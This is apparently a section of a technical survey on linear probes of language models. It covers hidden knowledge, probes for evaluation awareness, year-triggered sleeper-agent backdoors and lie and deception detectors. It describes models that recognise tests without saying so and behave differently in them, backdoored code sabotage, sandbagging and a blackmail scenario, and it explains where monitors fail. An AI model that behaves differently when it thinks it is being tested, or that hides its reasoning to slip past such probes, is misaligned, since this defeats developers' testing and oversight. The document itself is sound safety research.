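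The "saying" half of the title has weaker support. A confidence score for the final answer is not a statement about an earlier step, and the study did not ask the models directly whether an earlier step was wrong. Telling one model to recheck its work changed none of 65 final answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The general reminder didn't help, but the model might still have found the error if asked about the step itself.

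The probe also failed to predict whether a planted error would turn a correct final answer into a wrong one, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. Goel and colleagues had trained it to detect errors, so a probe trained on final outcomes might do better. The AUROC estimates are also imprecise because the models gave few correct answers that a planted error could change. Without a planted error, the model that wrote out its reasoning solved only 12.8% of the problems, and the other four models solved 23% to 31%.

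### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues offer the strongest challenge to claims of hidden knowledge. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model had to reply YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others was a valid conclusion made invalid by a single change in meaning.

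The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%. The material contained 30 proof structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure they had not used to train it or to choose its layer.

Then they looked at the logit margin, which is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO:

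*m* = (*u*_YES − *u*_NO)·*h*

Here *h* is the final activation, and *u*_YES and *u*_NO are the output layer's weights for the two words. The margin *m* is therefore a weighted sum of activation components, like the score of a linear probe, but its weights come from the model's own training. If the model must choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever *m* is above zero. The margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, although the printed answers gave no information about validity.

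Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 6 and 5, and two invalid ones have margins of 4 and 3. All four margins are above zero, so the model answers YES every time and gets two right. But both valid conclusions score higher than both invalid ones, so the AUROC is 1. Raising the threshold from 0 to 4.5 makes all four answers right without changing the order of the margins or looking at the activations.

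In the example, the average margin is 4.5, which is 4.0 standard deviations above zero. For Qwen3-0.6B, it was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The researchers fitted one threshold on 29 of the 30 proof structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Subtracting the median margin gave the same result and needs no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

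Adding four worked examples to the prompt had much the same effect. It moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the order of the margins stayed similar (rank correlation 0.79). When the model wrote out its reasoning first, accuracy reached 90.2%, about the same as the probe's. Moving a threshold can't explain this gain, since the best threshold on the original margins gives only about 81%. The written reasoning may have added computation that the model doesn't do when it answers immediately.

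The threshold also explains much of why accuracy depends on a prompt's wording. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with different phrasings, answer words and option orders. Across 90 combinations, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. A threshold fitted for one phrasing often worked poorly for another, so researchers have to refit it whenever the prompt changes.

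Larger models from the same family had less trouble with the threshold. Accuracy in the table is in percent.

| Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy when choosing YES or NO | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
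| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's free replies scored lower than the middle model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. A study that counted those replies as wrong and compared the model's score with a probe's would find a gap of several points that has nothing to do with what the model knows.

A small difference between the probe and the margin remains in the larger models. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 82 trials wrongly, and the probe got 63.4% of these right. The probe also made about 30 errors on trials the model had answered correctly, so its overall accuracy, 95.0%, was only slightly higher than the model's.

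### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three cases.

| Case | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A different threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Reading the activations |
| Absent | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither |

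Only the concealed case fits the usual idea of hidden knowledge. Qwen3-0.6B is mainly miscalibrated on the logic task, but a small concealed part explains why the probe scores about 0.08 higher than the margin.

The researchers designed a second task in which the wording of a conclusion does not reveal whether it is true. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to judge a statement about where it ends up. Each wrong position is the right one for another path, so a probe given only the position has an AUROC of 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which is close to the absent case. For paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This is the study's best example of concealment, although the probe still makes many mistakes.

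The label "absent" may overstate the third case, since the model might still encode the answer nonlinearly. The scheme also omits a fourth pattern that the researchers found. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to reply "B" for valid and "A" for invalid, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, which means it separated valid from invalid almost perfectly but in reverse. Reversing the answers would fix this, but moving the threshold would not.

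Even the logic probe's score of 0.964 reflects more than logical judgement. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe on the same model still reached 0.817, so many of the invalid conclusions were recognisable by themselves. For conclusions that swap who does what, such as "the dog chased the cat" for "the cat chased the dog", the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so it must have relied largely on the premises for those pairs.

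### When the answer's own text gives it away

When a model can answer only YES or NO, its text can't reveal much else. Villuri and colleagues also had models write out their own conclusions, a setup closer to that of Orgad and colleagues. Villuri's group then compared probes with a classifier that used ten simple features of the written answer, such as its length, its format and whether it was complete.

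With answers labelled as correct by keyword matching, the simple classifier had an AUROC of 0.870 on new kinds of proof and the probe had 0.856. With more careful labels from two large language models, the classifier's lead in the 4-billion-parameter model grew to about 13 points under a strict standard of correctness (0.947 against 0.818). Adding the probe's features to the simple ones didn't help. The models often failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, so the errors were visible in the text.

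Probes were also used to predict whether the model's answer would be correct before it had written anything. A classifier using four measures of a problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe on problems with new structures.

Keyword labels make the problem worse because they depend partly on the answer's wording, so any activation that encodes the wording will help predict them, even on new kinds of problem. These results show that a high AUROC for a probe on generated answers is evidence of hidden knowledge only if the probe also beats a classifier that reads the answer. Earlier probes on generated answers may still have found hidden knowledge, since other models and tasks produce other kinds of mistakes.

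### Thousands of labels against four examples

Researchers can fairly give a probe far more labelled examples than a prompt if they claim only that the activations contain certain information, because they might not find it with fewer labels. If they claim that a model cannot or will not state the information, they should give the prompt the same help. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions and gave P(True) no examples. Choo and colleagues used 1,600 labelled requests for the probes and four in the prompt.

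In principle, a linear probe on the final activation can do at least as well as the logit margin, because it could copy the output layer's weights for the two answers. Training on the exact task also lets the probe adjust those weights, while the model's weights have to work for every kind of text. A small lead for the probe is therefore expected even when the model's output leaves nothing out.

One way to make the comparison fairer is to fit the model's output using the same labels as the probe. Villuri and colleagues did this with a single threshold. A researcher could also fit a logistic regression to several output scores, much as Ghorbani fitted equally flexible readouts to layers and outputs. Another way is to tune the prompt on the probe's training data. Li, Cotterell and Sachan did this for parts of speech, and the tuned prompt outperformed a linear probe.

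Tuning a prompt on thousands of examples may teach the model the task instead of revealing what it already knew. Probes have the same problem. A text-only classifier trained on the same labels helps to judge both, because it shows how well the task can be learned without access to the model.

Varying the number of labels would also help. Gekhman and colleagues report that their probe did almost as well with 1,000 questions as with 2,000, so it had enough data. A more informative test would train the probe on only four or eight questions and put the same questions in the model's prompt as worked examples. If the probe still did better, its lead could not come from extra labels.

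### Which claims of hidden knowledge survive

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others have called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. This is convincing for claims based on printed YES or NO answers, but it doesn't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues. K depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change it. Gekhman and colleagues also computed P(True) from the model's scores for just two replies, so P(True) ranks answers in the same order as the logit margin. Their probe beat that ranking in all 12 comparisons.

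P(True) may have been at a disadvantage because the models had to reply "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. Villuri and colleagues found that letters can scramble or reverse a margin that works well with ordinary words. Nobody knows whether this happened here. Repeating the comparison with YES and NO as the replies, worked examples in the prompt and a baseline that detects shared names would show how much of the 40% gap remains.

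For now, the evidence supports only a limited form of the strict claim, which is that probes on the activations of these three models rank answers to obscure factual questions better than the output scores that Gekhman and colleagues tried. The finding about answers that the models never generate also holds, because it compares the probe with what the models produce in 1,000 attempts and doesn't depend on P(True). But Gekhman and colleagues go too far when they say that a model "perfectly knows" such an answer, since the probe may have partly relied on cues in the names.

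It is also unclear whether the gap between probes and models' answers persists in larger models. On the logic task, the smallest model's margin misordered 11.3% of pairs and its probe misordered 3.6%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 2.0% and 1.1%, so the gap nearly closed as both scores approached the maximum. Acharya and colleagues, who compared probes with answers about the letters in words, found no reliable trend with model size after accounting for probes that were already nearly perfect. The largest of their 16 models had 14 billion parameters, and the other studies of language models' answers described here used models with at most 9 billion.

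## Probing for evaluation awareness and deception

Evaluation awareness is a language model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used normally. Developers test models before release to find out how they will behave, and the results are much less useful if a model recognises the tests and behaves differently in them. Researchers can't look up whether a model took a particular prompt for a test the way they can look up whether Baghdad is in China. They usually measure this awareness by having another language model search the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests.

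Such remarks can become rarer while a model gets better at identifying tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures on two versions of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without a question about it | 11.0% | 2.3% |
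| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Judging by the remarks alone, the newer model seems less aware of being tested, but the later answers suggest the opposite. The answers don't settle the matter either, because a question about tests raises the possibility that this is one. The model can then search the whole conversation for clues it had not put together while working.

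A probe can be used without asking the model whether it is being tested, but it still needs labels. Labelling prompts by their source, either a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) or a log of real conversations, is unreliable because the model may not recognise the difference. A model may also recognise a test without acting on it, so *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) separates context probes, which read whether the model recognises the situation, from behaviour probes, which read what it is about to do.

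### Probes built from questions about tests

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues studied Llama-3.3-70B. They built their main probe from multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model was aware of being evaluated. They attached "yes" to one copy of each question and "no" to another. The probe's direction was the difference between the two sets' average activations at the answer tokens. To score a new prompt, they took the dot product of this direction with each token's activation and averaged the results.

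On prompts labelled as testing or deployment, this probe had an AUROC of 0.816. A probe built from the correct answers to that dataset's questions did slightly better, at 0.829, but transferred less well to other data. The baselines scored lower, with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for a count of special characters, and 0.517 for random directions. These baselines rule out some simple cues, but a classifier given the words of the prompts would be a harder test.

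Nguyen and colleagues then ran the probe on four datasets used to study deception. It classed as tests 100% of the prompts about insider trading, 94.2% of those about sandbagging, 80.6% of those about role-playing, and 37.0% of a set of short, realistic situations. The researchers suggest that the model may recognise many of these tests. However, all four datasets are tests, so a probe that had learned only what test prompts look like would give similar results. They also noticed that the probe tended to give high scores to prompts with a lot of formatting, and to real users' mathematics questions that resembled benchmark problems.

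Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the same method to 15 models ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They report that evaluation awareness grows with model size according to a power law, and that developers could use this law to forecast it in larger models.

The evidence for this law is weak, partly because of how Chaudhary and colleagues measured awareness. They used the distance between AUROC and 0.5, so 0.3 counts the same as 0.7. But each probe has a fixed direction from deployment to testing, so an AUROC of 0.3 means that it usually scores deployment prompts as more test-like and has failed to transfer. They also took each model's best layer, and larger models tend to have more layers and so more chances of a high score. In Gemma-3-27B, the best layer was the third, where the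 activations are still close to the words of the prompt. The main analysis leaves out the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute this to benchmark questions in those models' training data, but a law for forecasting should not depend on which model families are left out.

### Test or test format

Benchmark questions usually follow a rigid template, such as four lettered options, and users' messages rarely do. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova separated format from source by building all four combinations of benchmark or free format with test or real-user source. She had a language model rewrite real users' messages as benchmark questions. For tests in a free format, she used the first lines of dialogues from a conversation benchmark.

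She fitted logistic regressions to the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Standard training used only ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary users' messages, matched for length. Paired training used all four kinds of prompt. The table shows the percentage of prompts each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

| Prompts | True source | Standard training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
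| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| First lines of benchmark dialogues | Test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Users' messages | Ordinary use | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's classifications matched the format in every row. Rewriting users' messages in a formal academic tone, without a template, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure, not formality. The language model had filled in answers to some of the rewritten questions. Removing these raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the probe classified as tests from 55–70% to about 95%.

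Devbunova concludes that paired training lets a probe learn the underlying context. But the probe's test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognise the collections instead. Both probes also classed all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as ordinary use. This suggests the same problem, because a probe that had learned what tests have in common should have classed some of them as tests.

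It's also unclear whether the standard probe was wrong about the model. The first line of a dialogue doesn't suggest a test, so Llama may well have taken it for an ordinary message. A user's question with four lettered options looks like an exam question, so Llama may have taken it for one. The study shows that the standard probe doesn't detect where a prompt came from, but these labels can't be used to check whether it detects what the model recognised.

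### Type hints as a sign of recognition

One way to get a better label is to train a model organism whose behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used models trained to write more type hints (optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds) in test-like settings. They resampled parts of the models' reasoning until they detected no mention of a test, then checked whether the models still added the extra hints.

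The effect persisted in both model organisms. In the main one, based on Nemotron, type hints were still 7.0 percentage points more common in test-like settings. In a smaller one, based on Qwen3.5, the gap was 65.3 points. Linear probes trained only on examples without coding still had an AUROC of 0.81 on Nemotron's responses and 0.71 on Qwen's.

The probes might have detected only the type hints in the code. If the AUROC compares responses in the two settings, and each response either has hints or doesn't, a detector of hints alone would score 0.5 plus half the difference in hint rates between the settings. For Nemotron, that is 0.535, well below the probe's 0.81, so the probe must have detected something besides hints. For Qwen, it is 0.83, above the probe's 0.71, so hints alone could explain the probe's score. Either probe may also have picked up words in the prompt that distinguish the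 settings.

The result therefore supports the limited claim that a probe can still predict the setting when the reasoning no longer mentions it at all. Probes did worse on sandbagging in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, where they fell to chance on models that didn't mention the behaviour.

### A model that marks what it takes for a test

Donnelly and colleagues wanted a label for each individual prompt, and one that was not tied to coding. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to print the section sign, a symbol with no previous connection to tests, in its answer whenever it takes a prompt for a test. The training had two stages:

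1. They trained the model on 164,470 invented documents about a company whose "X100" models print the sign when they believe they are in a test. The model picked up the habit, but it also discussed tests and the sign at length in its reasoning.
2. They collected benchmark answers that contained the sign and replies to real users that didn't. Another language model removed all talk of tests and of the sign from the reasoning. They trained the organism to imitate 5,000 of these edited texts, then to prefer edited texts to rejected ones in 31,644 pairs. In half of the pairs, the rejected text also used the sign wrongly.

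The next table shows the percentage of prompts for which the sign appeared when the organism's instructions identified it as an X100 model. In the last two columns, the instructions also stated whether it was in an evaluation.

| Prompts | No statement | "Evaluation" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions on many subjects | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 63.2 | 83.3 | 0.9 |
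| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| Agentic Misalignment, simulated office scenarios | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| WildChat, real users' messages | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 |

One sentence in the instructions nearly eliminates the sign even on exam questions, so the sign depends on the idea of an evaluation and not only on the format. The organism also rarely states its recognition. Of the answers with the sign whose reasoning the researchers checked, 87% followed reasoning that never described the question as test-like.

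### Ten probes and two other methods

Donnelly and colleagues derived all the methods they tested from the original Qwen model, so none contained any information about the sign. Four of the ten probes were differences between average activations on prompts that state the situation, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The other six came from the original model's reasoning, by comparing activations just before sentences that mention a test with activations just before similar sentences in reasoning that never mentions one.

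The researchers also tried the Jacobian Lens, which estimates which words an activation is likely to make the model produce later. They compared its scores for words such as "benchmark" and words such as "customer". The third method was an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation inserted into its first layer. The researchers asked the oracle whether the model believed it was being evaluated or was in deployment.

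They collected activations at 11 positions before the sign appeared and measured how well each method predicted the sign within a single set of prompts. This is a stricter test than separating benchmarks from chat logs, because a probe can't score well just by telling two datasets apart. The table gives AUROC at the strongest position, which was just before the organism started its reasoning. EvalAwareBench and Triggers consist of harmful requests and tasks with added hints that the situation is a test.

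| Prompts | Best probe | Probe from 16 pairs of statements | Best lens score | Best oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.477 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661, with two good scores above it and two chance-level scores below. The researchers compared it with 12 neutral directions, whose layers they chose in the same way. The 95th percentile of these directions had a median AUROC of 0.692, so an unrelated direction could match the best probe by luck. The researchers also picked the "best" methods by their scores on these same prompts, which inflates those scores.

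The high scores on BBH mean little because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, better than any method in the table. The same cue can inflate scores at other positions. At the first token of the user's message, one probe had a median of 0.687, slightly above the neutral directions' 0.659, although the organism had processed almost none of the prompt by then.

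The oracle's special training seems to add little. The oracle scored 0.632, and a copy of the model with that training switched off reached 0.580 when the researchers let it use its own best question and layer. On the same question as the oracle, the untrained copy scored 0.362.

### Probes, transfer or marker

One possible cause of these failures is that the organism's recognition is not linearly decodable at all. One could test this by fitting a probe to the organism's own activations, with the sign as the label, and trying it on a benchmark left out of the training. Donnelly and colleagues kept their methods blind to the sign because a real monitor would have no such labels. Their results therefore show that ten particular directions failed, but they don't rule out that another linear probe could succeed.

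Transfer from the original model is a more likely problem. Six of the probes were trained on moments when the original model was about to mention a test, and the organism's training removed such mentions. A probe that mostly detects an upcoming remark about tests would fail on the organism even if the organism still recognises tests as well as before. The same problem could affect any monitor that is trained on spoken awareness and then used to detect unspoken awareness. The transfer didn't fail completely, though, because adding the direction from the 16 pairs of statements to the organism's activations changed how often the sign appeared, even though the same direction couldn't predict it.

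The sign is also an imperfect label. On prompts where the original model had said the question looked like a test, the organism printed the sign 72.4% of the time, compared with 16.5% on other prompts. But where the original model had suspected that the user was trying to test it, the rate was 10.6%, compared with 23.7% elsewhere. Because the sign tracks exam-like questions rather than suspicions about the user, a probe that correctly detected those suspicions would often disagree with it.

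A missing sign is particularly hard to interpret. In the office scenarios, the organism printed the sign in only 0.4% of cases even when its instructions said that it was in an evaluation. The researchers attribute this to the unfamiliar format, but the organism may also fail to print the sign elsewhere. Suppose it recognised every Triggers prompt as a test, though it printed the sign on only 4.8% of them. A perfect probe for recognition would then give every prompt the same score, and its AUROC would be 0.5, close to what the methods achieved.

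So the chance-level scores on Triggers and EvalAwareBench are weak evidence about whether the probes detect recognition of an evaluation. The WildChat scores are more informative, because real messages vary in how much they look like exam questions. The best probe did transfer to WildChat, but measuring how much the activations added would require a comparison with a text-only classifier for exam-like wording. The probe built from the 16 pairs of statements ranked WildChat prompts no better than chance. This is the most damaging result for current practice, because researchers have used such pairs both to detect and to change evaluation awareness. All these results come from one organism and one training recipe, so other organisms may give different results.

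### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that needs no labels for awareness. One language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second model reconstructs the activation from that text. The researchers trained both models to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. A person can then read the text and notice a property that nobody thought to probe for.

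They applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6. For each transcript, they chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses and counted the transcript as aware if a grader found a reference to a test in any of the 50 resulting texts. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

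A transcript counts if the grader finds a reference in any one of its 50 texts, so the measure is sensitive to rare errors. If the grader wrongly found a reference in one text in a thousand, independently each time, it would flag 4.9% of transcripts even if no text contained one. The texts also make false statements about the prompt at a substantial rate, though their general themes are more reliable than their details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the percentages between conditions rather than reading them as the model's degree of belief.

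As expected, when the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all of them. This is consistent with the measure tracking real awareness, but also with it responding to format. The texts that the grader counted as evidence of awareness included one that called a task "Consistent with swebench task format", a reference to a programming benchmark. A model may recognise the style of a benchmark without believing that someone is running a test.

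In an evaluation where the model could resort to blackmail, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed. The 50 tokens mostly fell outside the few sentences that mentioned a test, and even the texts for tokens near those sentences did not mention one.

### Models with planted triggers

Deception is similarly hard to label. Researchers can check whether a statement is false, but not whether the model intended to mislead anyone. Model organisms again provide labels, and in one well-known case the probes worked almost perfectly.

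Anthropic (2024) studied "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers used a probe to predict whether the model would insert a flaw from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt.

The researchers built the first probe from two short texts. In both, the model was asked whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted the activation at the end of the "yes" text from the activation at the end of the "no" text and used the difference as the probe's direction. The probe's AUROC was 0.993, even though neither text mentioned code or a year. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 0.99, and the method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, training methods and harmful behaviours.

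The same method did not separate the two years at all in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so the year in the prompt can't explain the result by itself. Even in the sleeper agent, the probe did not separate the years for questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally whichever year the prompt gives. This suggests that the probe detects what the model is about to do.

Two other checks make the result less impressive. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to helpfulness or danger, reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. That direction was chosen using the test data, which raised its score, but luck could not have produced a score that high if the two kinds of prompt had been hard to separate.

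In the middle layers, the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions was the largest source of variation among the activations, which is why many directions detected it. Anthropic warns that planting the trigger may have made this difference unusually prominent. A model that became deceptive during normal training might not have any such signal, and the experiment can't show whether it would.

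### Lies on instruction

Most other deception probes are trained on models that lie because a prompt tells them to. *Rift* (2026) reports a test of this kind of probe on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A logistic regression trained on honest and false answers in one subject separated honest from false answers in the other two without error.

New subjects are too easy a test here, for the same reason that new topics were too easy a test for truth probes. The lies in all three subjects came from the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. A stricter test would train the probe on lies elicited in one way and test it on lies elicited in another.

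Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) also trained a linear probe to contrast honesty with dishonesty, and presented it as a deception detector. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) retests a version of this probe and seven other linear probes for truth, lies or deception. The test uses answers from models playing characters who contradict the facts. Each probe keeps its original type and choice of token, so the probes differ mainly in their training data. The paper notes that the labels behind many "deception" probes only separate lies from honest answers.

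Detecting false statements is different from detecting deception. If a user asks a model to play a character who believes the Earth is flat, its false statements deceive nobody, but a probe that detects false statements will flag them. The probe would also miss a model that misleads someone by choosing which true facts to mention.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports that deception probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks do much worse when the style of the text changes. Training on a mixture of styles raised the average AUROC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983, in models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. This is good evidence that narrow training data caused much of the problem. It doesn't show that the probes would also recognise a new kind of deception, because the kind of deception stayed the same.

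### From a high AUROC to a useful alarm

Deception may be rare in ordinary use, in which case most of a monitoring probe's alarms could be false. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of the deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would catch 95 deceptive responses and flag 999 honest ones, so only 8.7% of its 1,094 alarms would be correct.

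In general, if a share *π* of responses is deceptive, and the probe catches a share *d* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of alarms that are right is

*πd* ÷ (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

When *π* is small, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Catching all 100 deceptive responses in the example would raise the share of correct alarms only from 8.7% to 9.1%. At 95% detection, half of the alarms would be correct only if the probe wrongly flagged no more than about one in 1,050 honest responses.

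AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on the cut-off. The next table assumes that the scores of deceptive and honest responses follow normal distributions with the same spread, and sets the cut-off so that the probe flags 1% of honest responses. Real scores may not follow these distributions, especially at the extremes.

| AUROC | Deceptive responses caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
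|---|---|---|---|
| 0.661 | 4 | 999 | 0.4% |
| 0.81 | 14 | 999 | 1.4% |
| 0.96 | 56 | 999 | 5.3% |
| 0.993 | 87 | 999 | 8.0% |
| 0.9975 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |

Under these assumptions, even a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 misses almost half of the deceptive responses. A study of a monitor should therefore report how many cases it catches at a fixed, low false-alarm rate. The honest responses used to set the cut-off should resemble real traffic, including fiction and role-play, because a cut-off chosen on plain factual answers could produce many more false alarms in use.

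A probe whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful as a first filter. In the example, people or a slower monitor would check 1,094 responses instead of 100,000 and still see 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. But the alarms would be a poor basis for automatic action, such as blocking a user or reporting that a model is deceptive. The error rates also hold only for the model they were measured on, and training a model against a probe can make that probe unreliable.

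## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Suppose an activation has two components, and the rest of the network uses only the first to compute its answer. If the second component records the tense of a sentence, a probe can read the tense perfectly, but changing that component would not change any answer. The probe could score equally well on a network whose answers do depend on tense. A researcher has to change either the network's training or its activations to tell the two networks apart.

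### Tense in a network that doesn't need it

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, changed the training data. They trained networks to classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it can't help a network classify them. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on the same number of pairs from the full collection. They repeated the experiment with pairs whose subjects are all singular, and with pairs whose objects are all singular.

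They then probed the sentence vectors for each property, using sentences in which the property does vary. No word that carries the label appeared in both the training and test sentences. The probe was nonlinear, with one hidden layer. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent for one network design, an LSTM that averages its activations over the sentence. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varies in training | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | New word vectors, property varies in training | New word vectors, property constant |
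|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Probe accuracy was almost the same whether or not the task could use the property. It depended much more on the source of the word vectors. Accuracy was about 10 to 20 points lower with new vectors than with vectors already trained on other text, so a considerable part of what the probe read came from that earlier training. The control was imperfect, because the rules for finding past-tense verbs agreed with Conneau and colleagues' labels only 89% of the time. But removing most of the variation in tense should still have lowered the scores if they were high mainly because tense was useful for the task.

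In an artificial version, the sentences were strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and the second string "followed" if it began with the same letter as the first. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* at a random position in half of the strings. A probe could detect the *c* well above chance, although the *c* was irrelevant to the task. The probe did worse on networks with smaller vectors, which suggests that networks are more likely to retain irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

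These experiments show that a network can encode a property it doesn't need, but the networks trained on varied sentences may still have used tense.

### Removing every direction a linear probe can find

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by deleting a property from a trained model's activations. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a linear probe for the property.
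2. Change every activation so that the probe's weighted sum is always zero.
3. Fit a new probe to the changed activations and repeat, until a probe does at most one percentage point better than always choosing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the model on the changed activations and measure how much worse it does its task.

For a probe with a single weight vector *w*, step 2 is the projection

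*h*′ = *h* − ((*w*·*h*) ÷ ‖*w*‖²) *w*

With several labels and a weight matrix *W*, the activation becomes (*I* − *W*⁺*W*)*h*, where *W*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *W*. With one label or several, the original probe then gives every input the same score.

The four activations from the comparison of fitting methods show how the procedure can remove too much. The positive examples are at (3, 1) and (5, 3), the negative ones are at (1, 1) and (3, 3), and the direction (1, −1) separates them. Projecting out this direction moves the positive examples to (2, 2) and (4, 4) and leaves the negative ones where they are. All four points now lie on one line, but a threshold can still classify three of them correctly, so the procedure continues. The second round removes the direction (1, 1) and moves every activation to (0, 0), which erases all other information along with the property.

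Elazar and colleagues therefore compared the effect of each removal with that of removing the same number of random directions. They used the last layer of BERT, whose activations have 768 components, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. BERT could see the word in this test, so it was right 94% of the time before any removal. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

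| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
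| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can decode but the output doesn't need. A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information slightly improved word prediction. BERT may still have used it in an earlier layer. For part of speech with 12 tags, removing the information lowered accuracy far more than random removal did, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. For grammatical links, random removal did nearly as much harm, so the low final accuracy is weak evidence that BERT uses them.

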